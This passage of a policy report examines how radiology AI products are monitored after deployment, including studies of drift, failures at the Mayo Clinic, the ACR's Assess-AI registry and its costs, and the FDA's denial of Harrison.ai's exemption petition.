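The simulated deployment in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* is a test of whether monitoring can detect a change in how readers respond to AI. The system processed 898 chest X-rays at one British trust and 564 at the other. Four readers at each trust then judged 18 exams in each of ten sessions, either accepting the AI's whole output or rejecting it. Acceptance rose at one of the trusts, from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth in the fitted trend. Neither vendor updated its product during the study, so the rise came either from the readers or from easier cases happening to fall in later sessions.

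The evidence for a real change is weak. The overall trend was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but no individual reader crossed the control limits, and one became less inclined to agree with the AI. These readers were senior trainees who fitted the sessions around clinical work, whereas the experienced radiographers at the other trust had time set aside. The readers may have learned when the AI was reliable, or they may have stopped checking it, but the study had no ground truth to distinguish the two. Either way, a hospital with alarms only for falling concordance would not be alerted to a rise like this.

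FAMOS also monitored the images and the AI's outputs, neither of which required labels. It marked 78 of the 898 X-rays at the first trust as unusual, and most had quality problems such as poor positioning. It also detected shifts in how often the AI products reported four findings, though some of these shifts may be due to chance because so many charts were running. The platform kept raw data for only 30 days, and the team lost the equivalent data from the second trust before analyzing it. Some of the authors work for Newton's Tree, the company that makes the platform.

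*Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar check on outputs. A graph in the paper shows a weekly score for one scanner, measuring how far the AI's results have moved from those at the start of deployment. The scanner's software is updated in week 6, and the score crosses its threshold in week 7. Staff pause the AI, correct the image preparation and return the AI to use, and the score is back to normal by week 10. The graph does not name a hospital and may be an illustration, but the method is quicker than a monthly comparison with reports. Assess-AI already collects the AI results needed for such a check.

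The best account of real failures comes from the Mayo Clinic. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the clinic monitors 17 algorithms that it built itself and runs more than 10,000 times a week. Automated alerts go out daily, staff review dashboards and control charts weekly, and each algorithm has an annual review.

Weekly run counts fell to zero for two algorithms. One, which maps nerve pathways on MRI, stopped receiving scans because someone had changed the text description attached to the images. Changes to the technical systems had cut off the other, which outlines the prostate for radiation treatment, and Mayo retired it because an alternative was already in use.

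A third algorithm, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, failed increasingly often during 2024. Individual error reports showed no pattern, but the annual review traced many of the failures to new photon-counting CT scanners, and then to the large images and thin slices they often produce. Specialists needed a median of 44 minutes to prepare a case without the AI's outline, compared with 19 minutes with it. The failed runs often lasted over an hour. Mayo changed its rules to keep most such images away from the algorithm and began developing a replacement.

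None of these problems was a wrong diagnosis, and the staff found them without comparing AI results with reports. That fits RSNA's view that causes outside the model are more common. Mayo's experience may exaggerate how common they are, though, because its algorithms mostly outline organs or process images rather than make yes-or-no findings. Mayo's engineers can also see logs that a hospital using a commercial product may not have.

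### Failures that leave the rate unchanged

The concordance rate counts only exams that have an AI result, so it would miss the kind of failure that stopped two of Mayo's algorithms. Suppose a routing error keeps 300 of the 1,000 head CTs from reaching the hemorrhage detector. The other 700 still give a rate of about 94.5%, while around 30 patients with bleeds get no AI check. The accrual report would reveal the gap if the hospital kept sending reports and metadata for every scan. If the same error also kept those scans' data out of the registry, all three counts would fall, and the drop would look like a month with fewer scans.

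The registry also cannot detect late results, because its specification has no field for processing time. Yet the American College of Radiology told the FDA that monitoring should cover both processing time and downtime. An alert that arrives two hours after the radiologist has read the scan is useless for triage, but the registry counts it as agreement if it matches the report.

An update could inflate every AI risk score by a fifth without lowering concordance, as it could with measurements that radiologists copy into their reports. Confirming a score that predicts a future event, such as a fracture, takes years of follow-up, and the ACR told the FDA that current infrastructure can't easily solve this problem. The ACR's published list of use cases contains no risk scores, and its only numerical estimate is bone age, which a radiologist can assess independently.

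Even a failure that lowers the rate may continue for weeks before the monthly update shows it. In the scanner example, the detector misses 20 more bleeds than usual each month. Radiologists still read every scan and should find most of these bleeds, but those scans no longer move to the front of the queue. At the site with 200 scans, the detector would miss about 50 extra bleeds in the 13 months that a concordance chart takes, on average, to signal the drop. A hospital that knows the date of a scanner upgrade can review a batch of scans in the first week afterward instead of waiting for the dashboard or the chart.

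## Who takes part, and whether participation should be required

A comparison with the national rate is of little use if few hospitals contribute to it. In the most recent public count, only four health systems were fully live in Assess-AI, and dozens more were signing contracts or setting up. The count comes from Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*, an undated interview with the ACR's chief executive, Dana Smetherman. The interview is probably from 2025, because it describes foreign health systems asking about programs like ARCH-AI, and by early 2026 an ACR column was announcing that ARCH-AI would open to sites abroad. Many of the systems that were still joining may have gone live since.

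The count of live systems is easy to confuse with two larger figures, one from the same interview and one from the American College of Radiology's December 2025 letter to the FDA.

| What the figure counts | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Health systems live in Assess-AI | 4 | Probably 2025 |
| Health systems with ARCH-AI recognition | 22, with 965 facilities | Probably 2025 |
| Facilities using ACR Connect for any ACR program | 2,321 | December 2025 |

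The average ARCH-AI system had about 44 facilities. If the four live systems were that size, they had about 175 facilities in total, under 8% of the number using ACR Connect.

With so few systems, the national rate for one vendor's hemorrhage detector could come from one or two of them. Suppose a system supplies half the exams behind the national rate and its own concordance falls by two points. The national rate then falls by one point, so the dashboard shows a gap of one point instead of two. The ACR told the FDA that it can also compare a site with others that use different products for the same task. That comparison includes more sites, but a gap could then reflect a difference between products.

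The ACR doesn't seem to have published a list of Assess-AI sites. It has named some ARCH-AI sites, including Northwell Health in New York and, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR names first international ARCH-AI site*, the University Hospital of Bern in Switzerland.

Vendors can make joining easier by building the data feed once for all their customers. Blackford, which sells a platform for running AI products from different companies, demonstrated such a feed at RSNA's 2024 meeting. Its platform sent report text and AI results to the Assess-AI app, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Blackford partners with the American College of Radiology's Assess-AI Registry*. The demonstration used simulated data for hemorrhage and fracture detection, so it is evidence that the connection works but not that hospitals use it. Aidoc wrote in an undated post that its products, combined with workflow software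 from Nuance, were contributing to a "recently launched" Assess-AI registry, which may have been an earlier version of the project.

### What joining takes

An organization already in NRDR adds Assess-AI by ticking a box in an online portal. A new participant pays a one-time fee of $500 and signs a participation agreement and a business associate agreement, the contract US privacy law requires when an outside body handles patient data.

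The fee for Assess-AI itself depends on the number of radiologists and imaging locations, not on the number of AI products. According to the American College of Radiology, it ranges from $1,500 for a practice with no more than five of each to $12,500 for one with more than 55 of each. The published schedule doesn't give the period the fee covers, but a yearly charge seems likely for a continuing service. A practice with five radiologists would pay at least $300 per radiologist, while a group of 200 with more than 55 locations would pay about $63 per radiologist.

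ACR Connect is free, but someone has to install it, link it to the hospital's systems and check that de-identification works. The ACR then holds an overview session and a training session. Coombs and colleagues expect most of the staff time to be needed at the start and around events such as scanner upgrades and AI updates. They also expect the dashboards to reduce manual auditing, but they don't say how many hours staff would spend or save.

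Reviewing discordant cases could cost more than the fee. The hospital in the earlier example, with 1,000 head CTs a month, would have about 66 such cases for one product. At five minutes each, that is 5.5 hours a month, or 66 hours a year. Assuming a radiologist's time costs $200 an hour, the review would cost about $13,000 a year, more than the highest fee on the scale. A practice with 200 scans a month would need only about an hour a month, but it would be much less likely to notice a real decline.

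### Why radiologists don't monitor their AI

*How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* reports interviews with six radiologists in the US and ten in Europe, held between April and June 2024, before Assess-AI launched. Ten of the 16 weren't monitoring their AI. Most of those ten had projects still in early validation, so inexperience partly explains the lack of monitoring.

The most common complaint was a lack of time and resources. One radiologist had done the work voluntarily, with no pay or recognition for the hours. Others said that when colleagues are asked to click "agree" or "disagree" after each AI result, some never do, and the rest tend to record errors and skip the normal cases. Vendor support varied, and one participant's vendor had offered no suggestions for monitoring and no way to send feedback. Agreements on sharing patient data were slow.

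Assess-AI removes some of these obstacles. It requires no clicking, it collects routine cases along with the errors, and it comes with a standard contract and software that de-identifies the data. Staff still have to find time to investigate discordant cases. Assess-AI also relies on automated report reading, which two participants doubted. One asked how a hospital would validate the language tool and how much uncertainty the tool would add.

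The sample was small, and the interviewer, who worked at a radiology AI company, already knew nine of the participants. But all 16 had experience of radiology AI or an interest in it. If they struggle to find the time, a small practice with no AI specialist will probably struggle more.

### Recognition, guidance and accreditation

The ACR already encourages participation through its other programs. To earn ARCH-AI recognition, a facility attests that it has a way to monitor its models and has registered for Assess-AI, according to ACR's *ARCH-AI Site Attestation Information*. Coombs and colleagues instead describe the criterion as "contributing to" the registry, and an archived ACR page calls it "participating". But registering must have been enough in practice, because when 22 systems held recognition, only four were live, so at least 18 had earned it without a full data feed.

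In May 2026 the ACR's council approved a practice parameter (professional guidance) for imaging AI, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. According to the ACR, the parameter advises facilities to set up a governance group, keep an inventory of their AI products, test each product locally before use, watch for drift and safety problems, and define "stop rules" for when to switch a product off. The ACR doesn't name a particular registry in its summary of the monitoring advice.

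The accreditation program that the ACR announced on December 1, 2026, builds on the practice parameter. Imaging Technology News reported that it will assess continuous performance monitoring, governance, security, acceptance testing and staff training. The program also covers some AI that the FDA doesn't regulate. It is unclear whether a facility will have to use Assess-AI or may monitor its products another way.

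In March 2025 the ACR's leaders planned to end ARCH-AI once accreditation was in place, according to Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program*. If they do, and facilities can earn accreditation with any sound method of monitoring, facilities will lose one of their main incentives to join the registry.

### Harrison.ai's petition

In its December 2025 letter, the ACR asked the FDA to recognize participation in registries such as Assess-AI as helping manufacturers meet their duty to monitor products after sale. The ACR went further in February 2026, in comments on a petition from Harrison.ai, an Australian radiology AI company.

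Rubrum Advising, a consulting firm, had filed the petition for Harrison.ai in October 2025, seeking a partial exemption from 510(k) review for software that detects, diagnoses or triages possible abnormalities. Under the proposal, a manufacturer with one cleared product of this general kind could have sold new ones without a 510(k) submission, although it would have needed an earlier clearance for triage software to sell new triage software this way. In exchange, the manufacturer would have had to monitor performance after sale, make the AI results exportable and sell only to sites that trained their users.

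Harrison.ai's main complaint is that US rules suit narrow products and hold back broad ones. Its *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* describes systems that check a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings, while the company's nine US clearances cover 13 across chest X-ray and head CT. The company adds that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the US, and that the country could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033. It also objects to the cost of studies in which many radiologists read the same cases with and without AI.

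The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through 510(k) in 2025, according to Carey, so the process isn't blocking imaging AI in general. The 1% figure doesn't show that regulation is the cause, since hospitals also struggle to pay for AI and connect it to their systems. The point about broad products is stronger. Quibim, another vendor, told the FDA that manufacturers had to pursue single-finding clearances that don't reflect how radiologists read scans, as quoted in Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*.

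### The ACR's argument for a requirement

The ACR didn't endorse the petition but recommended conditions in case the FDA granted it, including participation in an independent national registry. Manufacturers would have to show that their products could send data to such a registry, "for example, ACR Assess-AI". They would be allowed to sell exempted products only to sites that had signed a contract to take part for as long as they used the product.

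The American College of Radiology (ACR) starts its argument from the claim that a product's performance differs between hospitals and changes over time. The mathematical effect of disease prevalence and the Mayo Clinic's experience both support this. The argument also depends on the claim that existing safety reporting misses such changes, and the ACR has a good case for it. The FDA's main database for device problems, MAUDE, relies on people filing complaints. The ACR points out that radiologists who disagree with an AI result rarely report it, and instead write the correct finding and move on.

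The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025), which has nearly 5,000 member hospitals and other health care organizations, makes a similar criticism. The database has categories for malfunction, injury and death but none for gradual loss of accuracy. RSNA (2026) calls the existing surveillance of AI devices "underdeveloped".

It is less certain that Assess-AI could fill the gap. The petition covered software for diagnosing lesions suspicious for cancer, but none of the registry's twelve published use cases is cancer detection. A product that reports 100 findings would also far exceed the current list. Each new use case needs a tested prompt, and comparisons mean little until several sites have sent data. According to the early-2026 ACR column, some use cases were ready but no site had started using them.

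The ACR argues that compulsory participation would make the data consistently available across settings. It would also correct a bias in who joins. Hospitals that volunteer probably have better-run AI programs, so a national rate based on them may look better than typical practice. But the proposal would have covered only products exempted from 510(k). A hospital could have avoided the obligation by buying a product that had gone through 510(k), and the registry would still have sampled only part of the market.

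RSNA opposed the petition. It instead wanted vendors and users to report performance problems directly to the FDA, and the agency to require advance plans for product updates. This would cost a small practice much less than a registry, but it relies on somebody noticing a problem and taking the trouble to report it, which is the weakness the ACR identified in MAUDE. The ACR also suggested a new channel for hospitals and registries to report to the FDA, so direct reporting and a registry could be used together.

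### How independent the registry is

The ACR column describes the college as an "independent trusted third party". Unlike a vendor's own monitoring service, the college is independent of the companies whose products it monitors. Lunit, which supported the petition, introduced a tool in November 2026 that lets breast imaging sites track how Lunit's own AI performs, according to Imaging Technology News' *Lunit Introduces AI Monitoring to Aid Breast Imaging Programs* (2026). Lunit knows its product well but has an obvious interest in the results. One radiologist in the interview study objected to letting vendors "mark their own homework".

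But the ACR has its own interests. It represents radiologists, whose reports are the registry's standard for judging the AI. A body without radiologist members might look harder for radiologists' errors. The ACR would also have gained financially from the rule it proposed. At current fees, a thousand participating practices would pay between $1.5 million and $12.5 million, before any discounts.

The words "for example" allowed for other registries, but the ACR calls Assess-AI the first of its kind, and it might have had no competitor for some time. The FDA could have reduced the conflict of interest by setting open criteria for registries, reviewing their fees and having outside experts check the accuracy of their labels. The ACR did accept one alternative in its comments. Manufacturers could use their own monitoring systems if these either connected to a registry or underwent independent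 assessment.

### Who would pay and do the work

The strongest objection to the ACR's proposal comes from its own members, whom it asked about the petition in January 2026. The ACR reported their concern that an exemption would shift responsibility for safety from manufacturers and the FDA to hospitals, without payment for the extra work. US radiology providers receive no dedicated payment for validating or monitoring AI. Large institutions might absorb the cost, but the ACR said most practices would have to rely on manufacturers' assurances. It added that an exemption could make billing codes for AI harder to obtain, because the criteria for the main type of code refer to FDA clearance.

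The ACR then recommended a contract requiring every site with an exempted product to take part in a registry. It didn't propose any payment for taking part or a lower fee for small practices. A practice with five radiologists can probably afford $1,500. Connecting the systems may be a bigger barrier, and a rural hospital may have nobody to do it.

In December 2025, the AHA responded to a general FDA request for comments on monitoring AI devices, not to the petition. It wanted the FDA to set monitoring standards for vendors, scaled to each product's risk, and to keep the burden on users low. It warned that rural and other safety-net hospitals may lack the staff for continuing evaluation, and that many of them haven't adopted AI at all. It suggested training, technical help and possibly grants.

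The AHA didn't comment on a compulsory registry. But it holds that vendors must be accountable for the tools they sell, and a contract that makes hospitals responsible for supplying the data fits poorly with that view. It was more sympathetic to the idea behind the petition, and encouraged the FDA to explore letting manufacturers submit detailed monitoring plans in return for simpler 510(k) clearance with fewer applications.

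### The FDA's decision

The FDA denied the petition on April 1, 2026. It rejected the idea that one clearance establishes a manufacturer's competence to develop other products. As evidence, it cited every 510(k) submission under one product code over several years. It had put each of them on hold, partly because of problems with the performance testing or its results, and many came from manufacturers with an earlier authorization.

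Harrison.ai takes the same statistic as a sign that the FDA should reconsider its evidence standards. Either reading is possible, because the figure doesn't separate products with real faults from those that merely needed better paperwork. It does undermine the petition's assumption that experienced manufacturers will reliably test new products adequately by the FDA's standards.

The FDA also objected that manufacturers would decide for themselves what monitoring was enough, and that it would have no mechanism to evaluate their plans. It cited the limitations of monitoring after sale as well, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The petition had argued that the FDA could grant the exemption under its existing powers, AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* reports, but the FDA replied that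 it legally could not (Al-Faruque, 2026, *This Week at FDA*).

A compulsory registry would have answered part of the objection about monitoring plans, because an outside body would have measured every manufacturer's products the same way. It couldn't have replaced testing before sale, because a registry detects a poor product only after hospitals have used it on patients and perhaps, as the FDA noted, only after a misdiagnosis.

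Because the petition was denied, the situation in which the ACR had asked for compulsory participation no longer applies. Its December 2025 request didn't depend on the petition and is easier to defend, since hospitals would remain free to decline. But manufacturers would receive regulatory credit for data that hospitals pay a fee to submit and spend staff time checking. Asking manufacturers to cover the registry fee and some of the review time would be fairer. Two radiologists in the interview study similarly suggested that vendors could compensate hospitals for performance data with payments, discounts or paid research time.
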